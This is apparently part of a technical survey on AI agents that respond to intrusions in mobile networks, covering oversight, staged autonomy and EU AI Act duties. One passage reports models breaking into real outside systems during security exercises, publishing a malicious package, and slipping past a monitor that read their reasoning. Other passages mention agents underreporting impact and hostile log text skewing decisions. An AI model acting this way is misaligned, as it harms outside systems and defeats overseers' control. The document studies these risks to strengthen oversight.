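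The limits are also looser for configuration changes than for containment, which is odd because a bad configuration can do more harm. The extra validation step partly makes up for this. The numbers are only examples, and Berroubache found that choosing good limits took several rounds with the security team and far more work than writing the code.

### An agent that rates its own proposals

The weakest part of the design is that the agent proposing an action also estimates the action's impact and its own confidence. If a containment action would affect 0.3% of traffic but the agent reports 0.1% with a confidence of 0.95, the policy executes it, because its rules use the agent's estimate rather than the actual impact.

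An agent can underestimate the traffic at risk without being deceptive. The AT&T change that caused the outage was meant to add capacity, so a reasonable estimate might have been close to zero, but the outage affected every user. Hostile text in a log could also lower the estimate. The confidence score is also unreliable unless it is calibrated, and calibration alone doesn't make a threshold of 0.9 safe. Berroubache mentions hundreds of cases a day. If the system executed 200 containment actions a day, each with a well-calibrated confidence of exactly 0.9, about 20 of them would be wrong.

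Experiments with simulated incidents give further reason for caution about a model's own judgement of when to act. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models of the time on 40 incidents each and recorded whether they contained the right targets. Results for three of them were:

| Model | Incidents where it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
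|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took containment actions against things they should have left alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest incidents with a wrong action mainly because it acted less often. In the incidents where it acted, it took at least one wrong action 72% of the time (45 / 62.5), against 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models may show more restraint, but a high detection score is no evidence that a model will avoid wrong containment actions.

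The obvious fix is to have something other than the proposing agent make the estimates. Berroubache already does this for one field, letting only the reviewer mark a configuration change as validated, because an agent should not be able to declare its own change safe. Ordinary software could likewise calculate impact from the network map and the number of customers currently connected, assuming the worst where data is missing. The operator could base confidence on how often similar actions have been right.

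Canale's simulation of a large company offers some support for limiting the model in advance, although the model there closed alerts rather than changing the network. In the complete system, software calculated a risk score from the linked evidence, and alerts scoring 0.9 or more went to analysts without a call to the model. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 cases and lost none of them. In three new simulations it lost four, so the limit reduced the damage from the model's errors but did not prevent them all.

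In hindsight, Berroubache would also split the reviewer in two. One part would check the policy before an action, and the other would check afterwards whether the action had the expected effect. An operator could use the second part to compare estimated and measured impact and find an agent that regularly underreports impact. That would improve later decisions, but the customers affected by the first mistakes would already have lost service.

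### Seconds against milliseconds

The Orange system takes a few seconds from the first model call to the policy decision. That may be fast enough for some parts of the network, but not for the radio network's near-real-time controller, which has only 10 milliseconds to 1 second to act. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) also describes a slower controller for less urgent policy and a proposed type of application inside the base station that would act in under 10 milliseconds.

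A few seconds is quick for revoking a stolen password or isolating a compromised server, which might take an analyst an hour, but it is too slow for the near-real-time controller. A small model that makes one narrow check can be fast enough. Dayaratne and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took about 30 milliseconds per detection. A chain of agents that retrieves information and reviews a plan takes too long.

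Many claims about speed also have little evidence behind them. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on systems that interpret requests or choose actions for a network. Fifty claimed that their system fitted a control loop or a time budget, but only four supported the claim with a measurement that matched it. Only nine reported how long the slowest 5% of decisions took, which often determines whether a system misses its deadlines.

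Response times measured on single requests are misleading partly because they leave out time spent waiting in a queue. Suppose a system takes three seconds per alert, handles one at a time, and receives an alert every two seconds. After a minute, 30 alerts have arrived and the system has dealt with 20, so the next one waits about 30 seconds. In a test by Li and colleagues, a system met a ten-second limit for every request sent on its own, but for none when about five requests arrived each second. Attacks can produce many alerts at once, so the queue may be longest just when a fast response is most needed.

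Li and colleagues also distinguish between a controller acknowledging a command and the command having its intended effect. A controller may confirm that it has accepted a command to limit a phone, but only later measurements can show that the flood has stopped. The time budget should also include the time needed for that check.

*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) recommends a division of work much like the one the NGMN Alliance expects, with language models planning over seconds or minutes and simple controllers reacting in milliseconds. For the flooding phone, a fixed rule could apply a mild limit at once. The language model could then take several seconds to examine the evidence and propose keeping, lifting or replacing the limit. The model's slowness is less dangerous this way because the network already has some protection while it works. However, the paper points out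 that nobody has yet formally analysed whether radio control loops that include a language model remain stable.

### Learning responses by trial

Developers can train a model on the results of its actions instead of relying on a general model's judgement. Cao, Lin and colleagues did this in *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) with SecLoop, a system built on Qwen2.5 7B for zero-touch networks. Its responses include closing ports, changing firewall rules, blocking addresses, stopping processes and isolating machines.

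Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a summary of the alerts and a list of available tools, and writes seven candidate responses.
2. Software creates pairs of virtual machines, one to attack and one to defend, and applies a response to each defending machine.
3. The attacking machine runs a scripted attack. The software records whether the response ran, whether the attack worked and whether the defended service stayed available.
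4. Each response earns a reward. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses that scored above the group's average.

A second language model reduces the reward for any response it classifies as too extreme. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy by 10.0%, while removing the rewards for running correctly and stopping the attack lowered it by 26.9%. This is evidence that feedback from a working environment improves responses more than a well-written prompt alone.

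Cao and colleagues count a response as correct only if it runs, stops the attack and causes no disruption. This is a much better measure than detection accuracy, because a system can't score well by blocking everything.

| Where the model ran | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Server with a powerful graphics card | 92.71% | 0.74 seconds |
| Small edge computers | 91.35% | 48.19 seconds |

Accuracy barely changed on the smaller hardware, but the time rose 65-fold to 48 seconds, long enough that a fast attack could do a lot of damage. GPT-4.1, without SecLoop's training, came within about 1.2% of SecLoop's accuracy on average, so the main benefit of the training may be that a small model can run on the operator's own equipment.

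The tests were easier than live response in several ways. The software applied the defence before it launched the attack, so the accuracy doesn't show whether SecLoop could remove an attacker who had already broken in. The tests used genuine attacks, so they don't show how often the system would disrupt a customer's service after a false alarm. The service check covered a few machines in a laboratory and gave only a yes or no. On a mobile network, many customers may share one public internet address, so blocking that address could cut off hundreds of people, even if a similar block looked harmless between two virtual machines.

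About one response in 14 failed even on the fast server. Cao and colleagues don't say how many of these failed to stop the attack and how many disrupted the service, although an operator would want to know. They plan to add a separate model that can stop high-risk actions, and formal checks against fixed security rules.

### A loop that explains its actions

*On Combining XAI and LLMs for Trustworthy Zero-touch Network and Service Management*, by Mekrache, Mekki and colleagues, uses a closed loop from the French research institute EURECOM to adjust the processor and memory limits of a cloud application. A conventional classifier handles detection, and a language model explains the change and carries it out. The loop does not respond to intrusions, but it is a useful test of giving a language model both tasks.

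XGBoost first predicts whether the application will respond too slowly. SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, then scores each measurement by how far it pushed the prediction towards "too slow" or "fast enough". For example, a score of −2.56 for processor use points to a shortage of processing power. Llama 2 turns the scores into a plain-language explanation and recommends new limits. It converts the recommendation into JSON in a second call, and the software applies it if automatic operation is on.

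The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced a correct update in 89 of 100 randomly generated cases, and GPT-4 did so in 91. In six of its 11 errors, Llama 2 left out a resource that needed more capacity. In four it set a limit below the old one, and in one it wrote unreadable JSON. Each decision took about 8.5 seconds, including 5.9 seconds for the explanation.

A few lines of ordinary code could avoid those errors. To count as correct, an answer had to raise the limit for every resource with a negative score, but by any amount, so an answer that gave the application a hundred times the memory it needed would have passed. In the live experiment, two simpler controllers without a language model achieved similar response times, so the model's main contribution was the explanation.

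Mekrache and colleagues judged the explanations by comparing them with texts written by ten experts. Llama 2 70B came closest, and they conclude that its explanations are trustworthy. But similar wording doesn't prove that an explanation is right about a particular case. The loop could also make an attack more expensive for the operator. A flood raises processor use, so the system might explain the shortage accurately and respond by giving the attacked application more capacity. An intrusion monitor would need to check the cause of the load before the system adds capacity.

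### When a model goes beyond its task

An agent with powerful tools may also take actions that nobody intended. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

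Anthropic found two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they took harmful actions to finish the task. They didn't try to hide what they had done or pursue other goals. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

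These models had instructions to attack and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the rates don't predict how often a defensive agent would overstep. But they show why network access and permissions should limit an agent, as well as its prompt. For example, an agent that investigates one gateway should have no credentials for the others.

In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A reviewer in a 5G core that reads a proposing agent's explanation could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to base its approval on the proposed command and independent measurements of the network.

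## Human oversight and how authority is granted or withdrawn

People have to set the permissions and policy gates that limit what an agent can do, and change them as evidence comes in. They also have to decide which actions need a person's attention, and when.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can oversee an automated response in three ways:

- **Approval:** the system proposes an action and waits until someone accepts it. Engineers call this a human in the loop.
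- **Supervision:** the system acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. This is a human on the loop.
- **Audit:** someone examines finished actions, usually a sample of them, and nothing waits for the result.

Approval can prevent a mistake if the reviewer examines the case properly. Supervision can only limit the damage, and only if a person reacts before most of it is done. If a faulty monitor blocks one harmless phone every second and the supervisor takes five minutes to notice and stop it, 300 customers lose service. Supervision can't help when one automatic step disconnects everyone, as happened at AT&T. An audit can't help the first customer affected, but it can keep the same error from continuing for months.

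The right choice depends mainly on how fast the attack does damage and how easily the operator can undo the response.

| | Response is easy to undo | Response is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack does damage within seconds** | Act automatically with an expiry time, supervise, and audit a sample (limiting one flooding phone for ten minutes) | Allow one narrow emergency step that people approved in advance, and ask before doing more (cutting a gateway's link to an infected server, but not isolating the gateway) |
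| **There are minutes or hours to spare** | Ask for approval at first, and move to audit once the record is good (adding a rule that only raises alerts) | Ask for approval every time, from two people for the largest changes (reconfiguring the core) |

The radio network's fastest control loops act in under a second, too fast for a person to approve each action, so people can only approve the rule that selects the actions.

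The case for taking people out of decisions rests on delay and volume. The NGMN Alliance lists human oversight of major decisions as one source of delay in handling faults today. A ten-minute review does little harm when the threat is a password stolen last week, but it comes too late to stop a flood of traffic that takes a service down in one minute. People are also not reliably careful, as the skipped review before the AT&T outage showed.

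One reason to keep people involved is that an analyst may know things the telemetry doesn't show, such as that engineers are replacing equipment that night or that a phone belongs to a paramedic. A model that misreads one kind of traffic may misread it every time, and an attacker who discovers the mistake can trigger it at will. Software is so far a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer, since agents that reviewed their own decisions did worse in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. Someone also has to answer for the outcome, and NGMN holds operators accountable for every action their agents initiate.

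These arguments apply most strongly to different kinds of action, which reduces the conflict between them. Delay and volume matter most for small, frequent actions that an operator can reverse. Local knowledge and accountability matter most when an action is large and rare enough to justify ten minutes of an analyst's time.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the system escalates 500 cases a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. That is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, of work. Eleven analysts on eight-hour shifts could just about do it if they worked without a break. The number depends heavily on how long a review takes:

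| Time per case | Work per day | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 60 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

Li cites a range of times for analysts who sort alerts, with two minutes at the fast end, while Khanna and colleagues estimate that a full investigation takes an hour. An operator that plans for two-minute reviews is allowing time only for sorting, which may not be enough to justify isolating a server.

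Eleven shifts a day is 77 a week, so if each employee works five, the operator needs 16 people before allowing for holidays, illness or training.

Average workload figures understate how busy analysts are during an attack. With eleven analysts spread over three shifts, about four are on duty at any time. If an attack produces 100 escalations at once, those four need more than four hours to clear them, and most of the proposed responses will be out of date by the time someone reads them. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the system acts when the time runs out, it no longer needs approval, and analysts are only supervising it, with a delay before it acts. If it does nothing, an attacker can keep a real intrusion from being stopped by triggering many false alarms. A mild, temporary restriction is often a reasonable default for a single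 phone, but not for a piece of core equipment.

A simple capacity calculation can show that reviews are not being done as planned. If four analysts in total handle the 500 cases each day, they have less than four minutes per case. At ten minutes per case, they would finish 192, and the backlog would grow by 308 a day. So if the queue is empty every evening, the reviews are taking less time than planned.

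### Checking that the review is real

Approval rates provide another check. Suppose 25 of the day's 500 proposals are wrong and the analysts reject five. Even if all five rejections are right, 20 wrong actions go through.

In practice the operator doesn't know that 25 were wrong, so it has to plant cases whose answers it knows. Each week, software could mix 20 wrong proposals into the queue and keep any that an analyst approves from taking effect. If the analysts catch 12, the catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A few months of results narrow this range. The operator should also track how many correct proposals the analysts reject, because an analyst who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

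Planted cases matter more as the system improves, because few people would stay alert for errors that rarely occur. At ten minutes per case, an analyst reviews 48 cases in an eight-hour shift. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the analyst sees a wrong one about every 21 shifts, or about once a month.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice when the reviewer would have decided correctly without it. To measure it, an operator can show analysts some cases without the model's answer, record their decisions, then reveal the answer and let them change their minds. Suppose that on 100 cases where the model is wrong, analysts are right 80 times before they see its answer and 60 times after. The advice has led to 20 fewer correct decisions. The same test can measure how often good advice leads analysts to correct their mistakes, which is also needed to judge the system fairly.

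### Do experts trust rules that a model wrote?

The closest evidence from network security is the July 2026 study by Di Filippo and colleagues, who asked specialists to judge detection rules written by a language model. They invited 137 people and based their results on ten of them. Five were security researchers, two were professors and one was a doctoral student, so the group was quite unlike the staff of a busy operations centre. Four of the ten had at least three years' experience with intrusion detection software.

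The participants worked through three kinds of task:

1. They examined rules for the detector Snort, written by the open model DeepSeek-R1 70B, beside a description of the network and its known weaknesses. For each rule they decided whether they would adopt it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers had already removed rules with obvious fabrications.
2. They rated the model's explanations and estimated the work needed to repair the rules they rejected.
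3. They tried an interactive tool for generating, explaining and changing rules, then answered questions about its usability and how far they trusted it.

The participants judged 37.5% of the rules fit to adopt. In the smallest network, seven of the ten rejected the rule, with an average confidence of 4.0. Many of their objections were concrete. One participant noticed that a rule monitored port 22 for a service that runs on port 2222. Another found a rule that detected file-sharing traffic but whose message described an attack on remote logins.

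In the last of the more complex scenarios, six of ten participants accepted the rule, and confidence fell to 3.3. Di Filippo and colleagues think that as the context grew, people struggled to analyse rules in depth and focused on fragments. One participant confirmed only that the text the rule searched for was valid. This looks like the start of over-reliance, but the rule may simply have been better than the others.

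The study cannot show whether participants' trust matched the rules' correctness, because it counted a rule as "correct" if the participant was willing to adopt it. The researchers did not check these judgments against an independent measure, such as the rule's performance on recorded attacks. Some of the judgments were probably wrong. If all ten participants in the last scenario saw the same rule, either the six who accepted it or the four who rejected it were mistaken.

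More experienced participants seem to have been stricter. The four most experienced accepted 5 of 16 rules (31%). If the overall acceptance rate of 37.5% covers all 40 judgements, the other six accepted 10 of 24 (42%). With so few judgements, this difference could easily be chance.

Seven of ten participants agreed that the tool was easy to use, and its overall usability score was a respectable 67 out of 100. But their trust in it to deploy its own suggestions averaged only 2.0 out of 5. The paper also reports an average of 4.3 for the need to keep a person involved, but the answers in its table average 3.2, so the reported figure deserves little weight. The tool's explanations got middling ratings of 3.0 to 3.1.

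Most participants said that the human reviewer would be responsible if an approved rule missed an attack. That is a heavy burden for someone with four minutes per case. One of the most experienced participants said that the system might, over time, influence how reviewers approach detection. The study was too short to test this. Its participants also had more reason to be suspicious than an analyst who has approved good proposals for six months, because they knew they were there to judge a model's work and the model was often wrong.

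### What NGMN asks of operators and suppliers

NGMN Alliance expects operators to accept highly autonomous networks only when they trust the software as much as a skilled human operator. Its August 2026 requirements include the following:

- **Gradual autonomy.** A system that could act alone begins under human oversight or on a small part of the network, and gains responsibility as trust grows. A score based on measures such as decision accuracy, successful changes and false positives can guide this.
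- **Short-lived permissions.** An agent gets access for one task, and the access expires afterwards.
- **Override.** Engineers need consoles, fallback modes and a kill switch.
- **Orderly shutdown.** The switch must not make the system crash. It starts a controlled sequence that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs. A person can trigger it, and so can software when a measurement crosses a red line.

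NGMN does not say how many good decisions an agent must make before it gets more authority. A single trust score can also be misleading, because an agent that handles 10,000 easy flooding attacks correctly may score highly without ever having dealt with a stolen password. The operator should therefore keep a separate record for each type of action.

NGMN's requirements include a stable identity for each agent throughout its life, so that its history stays attached to it. But if the supplier replaces the model behind that identity, the old model's record becomes attached to the new one. NGMN recognises a related problem with agents that learn in service, which may no longer pass a test they passed before. Attaching the record to a specific combination of model, prompt and tools would solve both problems.

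NGMN reports that existing frameworks say too little about how engineers receive escalations, check them, and override or adjust an agent's decisions while the system is running. It warns that operators may each improvise a solution, leading to inconsistent safety practices. Many of the dashboards people would need do not exist yet. NGMN presents these as perceived gaps that others may already be closing, and says TM Forum has begun to define new roles and processes.

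The design of the screen can decide whether an override works at all. If an engineer has to open a ticket and log in to three systems to lift a block, the power to overrule exists but arrives too late. A usable escalation would put at least these items on one page:

- the exact command that the agent proposes
- the evidence for it, with text that an outsider could have written clearly marked
- the number of customers it would affect, calculated by ordinary software
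- the time left to decide, and what happens when it runs out
- one control to refuse the action and another to undo it later

### TM Forum's trust projects and Orange's path

TM Forum has made trust a theme of its work in 2026. In March it launched the first three projects of its AI-Native Blueprint, one of which covers the security of interactions between agents (TechAfrica News, *TM Forum Launches First Projects of AI-Native Blueprint to Scale AI*, 2026). In September it urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, 2026). TM Forum and Accenture are also developing a certification for trustworthy AI governance (Telecompaper, *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*).

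The most concrete project concerns what it calls zero-trust agents. TM Forum describes a model with four parts: identity, policy, observability and evidence. Only approved agents can operate, software checks each action against policy, engineers can see activity across the chain of agents and tools, and critical decisions are recorded. The team demonstrated this at TM Forum's DTW Ignite event in 2026.

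The project addresses a question that Pearce raised in November, after an AI system had reportedly entered an Australian government portal despite an initial refusal. Pearce asked how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did. Good records make audits possible and help engineers undo mistakes, but an approved agent can follow every policy, leave a perfect record and still block the wrong customer. The project also aims to put agents into production under governance controls within hours. That may be realistic for registering an agent and connecting its controls, but nobody can establish a low error rate that quickly.

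TM Forum's *Building trust in ANL4* addresses the quality of the decisions themselves. The project's members, who include Vodafone Turkey, MTN South Africa and the supplier Huawei, combine better data governance with a language model trained on past network operations. They propose to measure success by accuracy and error rates, which is the right kind of evidence, but the project summary gives no figures.

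Orange's agents in the 5G core already send doubtful cases to analysts. Philippe Ensarguet, the company's vice-president for cloud and software engineering, expects agents to assist people first, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across domains. Each step has to earn trust and prove its business value, according to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). This fits NGMN's gradual approach, but both leave the operator to decide what counts as earning trust.

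### Extending authority in four stages

The procedure below applies to one type of action at a time, such as limiting a single phone. Success with that action does not justify letting the system isolate a server.

1. **Shadow running.** The system receives live data and records the exact action it would take, but nothing happens on the network. Analysts judge the same cases without seeing its answers. The operator checks every case in which the system would have acted and stages some known attacks to see what it misses. A random sample of ignored traffic won't show this, because on the example network about five missed attacks a day would be hidden among 10 million flows.
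2. **Approval of every action.** An analyst accepts or refuses each proposal, and software carries out the accepted ones. The operator can now measure effects that shadow running can't show, such as whether a flood stopped, how many customers lost service and how long a reversal took. It also plants wrong proposals to test the reviewers, and it rehearses the shutdown.
3. **Limited automatic action.** The system acts alone within tight bounds. For example, it may limit ordinary customers' phones in one region, for ten minutes at a time, during hours when an engineer is watching, with no more than 20 limits in force at once. Analysts audit every action at first and a sample later. Anything outside the bounds still needs approval.
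4. **Wider action.** The operator relaxes one bound at a time, perhaps adding a second region and later the night shift. If errors rise, it then knows which change to reverse.

Analysts should keep judging some cases without seeing the system's proposals during the later stages. When they have seen a proposal, their approval is weaker evidence that the system was right, because they may have followed its advice.

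### Why 3,000 clean cases

How many error-free cases justify moving to the next stage? If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the operator needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For an error rate of 0.1%, p is 0.001 and n is 2,995. A system that made one mistake per 1,000 cases on average would have only a 1 in 20 chance of handling 2,995 cases without an error.

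| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The trial can continue after one error, but the number needed to support the 0.1% claim rises to about 4,700, and after two errors it rises to about 6,300. An operator must not discard the record after each error and start again with the same system. If the true error rate is exactly 0.1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of finishing with no errors, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one error-free run.

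The calculation also doesn't establish whether a 0.1% error rate is acceptable. At that rate, a system that limits 200 phones a day makes a mistake every five days on average, or 73 a year. That may be acceptable for a ten-minute limit on one phone but would be intolerable for isolating core equipment.

The count should include only cases in which the system proposed the action under test. Three thousand correct decisions to ignore harmless traffic are almost no evidence of how often its blocks are wrong. The cases must also be reasonably independent. If one flood produces 3,000 similar alerts, they count as closer to one case than to 3,000. If 2,900 cases are floods and 100 are scans, the operator can rule out an error rate above 0.1% for floods but only above 3% for scans.

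Collecting this evidence takes analysts 500 hours if they check 3,000 cases at ten minutes each. The trial lasts about two weeks if the system proposes 200 actions a day, or five months if it proposes 20. For a rare action such as isolating a core gateway, a trial may never collect enough cases to justify removing human approval, so such actions should continue to require it.

#### What restarts the count

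The result holds for one fixed system that meets one pattern of traffic. Changes that look minor can invalidate it:

- **The model or its hosting.** Mistral 7B raised far more false alarms once Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani moved it to an online service.
- **The prompt or the data in it.** Without one earlier message, the monitor that Dayaratne and colleagues built went from catching every attack to catching none.
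- **The traffic.** The threshold that Khanna and colleagues set for closing alerts missed its error target the following week.

A record the operator collected before the change would show none of these failures. A supplier may also retire a model version before a five-month trial ends, so an operator that needs long trials has a strong reason to run a model it controls.

Replaying stored cases makes the restart easier. At three seconds per case, a new version can work through 3,000 old cases in two and a half hours, and analysts then need to examine only the decisions that changed. Poor results are enough to reject the new version, but good results justify only a return to shadow running, not to automatic action, because old cases don't test how the system handles new traffic and developers may have tuned it on those cases.

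### Taking authority away

An operator should need thousands of cases to grant a model authority but very few to withdraw it. Waiting for statistical certainty before withdrawing authority leaves customers exposed while the model makes more errors.

Some events justify stopping all automatic action immediately:

- The system acts on protected equipment or outside its permitted list.
- An action affects more customers than its limit allows.
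- An action has no complete record.
- Hostile text in a log appears to have changed a decision.
- The override or the shutdown fails in a rehearsal.

Others justify a return to approval of every action while engineers investigate:

- The supplier or the operator changes the model, prompt, threshold or stored examples. A new version then goes back to shadow running.
- The daily number of alerts or proposed actions doubles without an obvious cause.
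- The system makes four wrong decisions in 1,000. If its true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 2% of the time.
- It disagrees more often with the independent detector.
- Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or their queue exceeds what they can handle.
- Telemetry arrives late or stops.

Software should apply as many of these triggers as possible, because the people who run a system that usually works have reasons to explain away a week of poor results. Someone outside that team should decide when to restore the system's authority.

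Stopping the system leaves its earlier actions in force, so an orderly shutdown has to deal with them. Lifting every block at once may set off a surge of reconnections like AT&T's. It is safer to stop new actions first, save the logs, list all the restrictions still in force and then lift them in batches. Fixed rules can keep limiting obvious floods in the meantime.

Withdrawing the system's authority to act also sends work back to people. If the system had been taking 200 actions a day and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one, that adds about 33 hours of work a day, or five extra shifts. An attacker may try to force this by causing false alarms until the operator switches the automation off. Operators therefore need staff on call and should practise working without the system.

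### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules according to risk, and its demands for human oversight apply to systems in the high-risk class. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
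- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the Act does not require a person to approve every action. Supervision with a working stop control may therefore be enough for some responses.

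It is less clear whether a language-model monitor counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers public communications networks. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as those that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, and it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

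The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 keep this distinction between safety and cybersecurity components, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the critical-infrastructure category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions together. On this reading, a monitor that only detects and contains intrusions probably falls outside the high-risk class, even if it acts automatically, because blocking an attacker is still a cybersecurity purpose.

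Because of the word "solely", an operator can't safely assume that the exclusion applies if the same agents also manage faults, balance load or keep emergency calls working. Adding an approval step doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class either. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, even if humans are involved.

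Product law provides a second route to high-risk classification. The European Commission has treated AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. This matters more to a manufacturer that builds a monitor into a phone or router than to an operator that runs one in its core network, but a supplier of radio equipment should check both routes. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) won't settle hard cases, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

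A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. These are the dates now in force, as listed in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

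The oversight duties for high-risk systems are therefore not yet in force in December 2026, partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Operators that install a monitor now must design its oversight without an agreed European standard.
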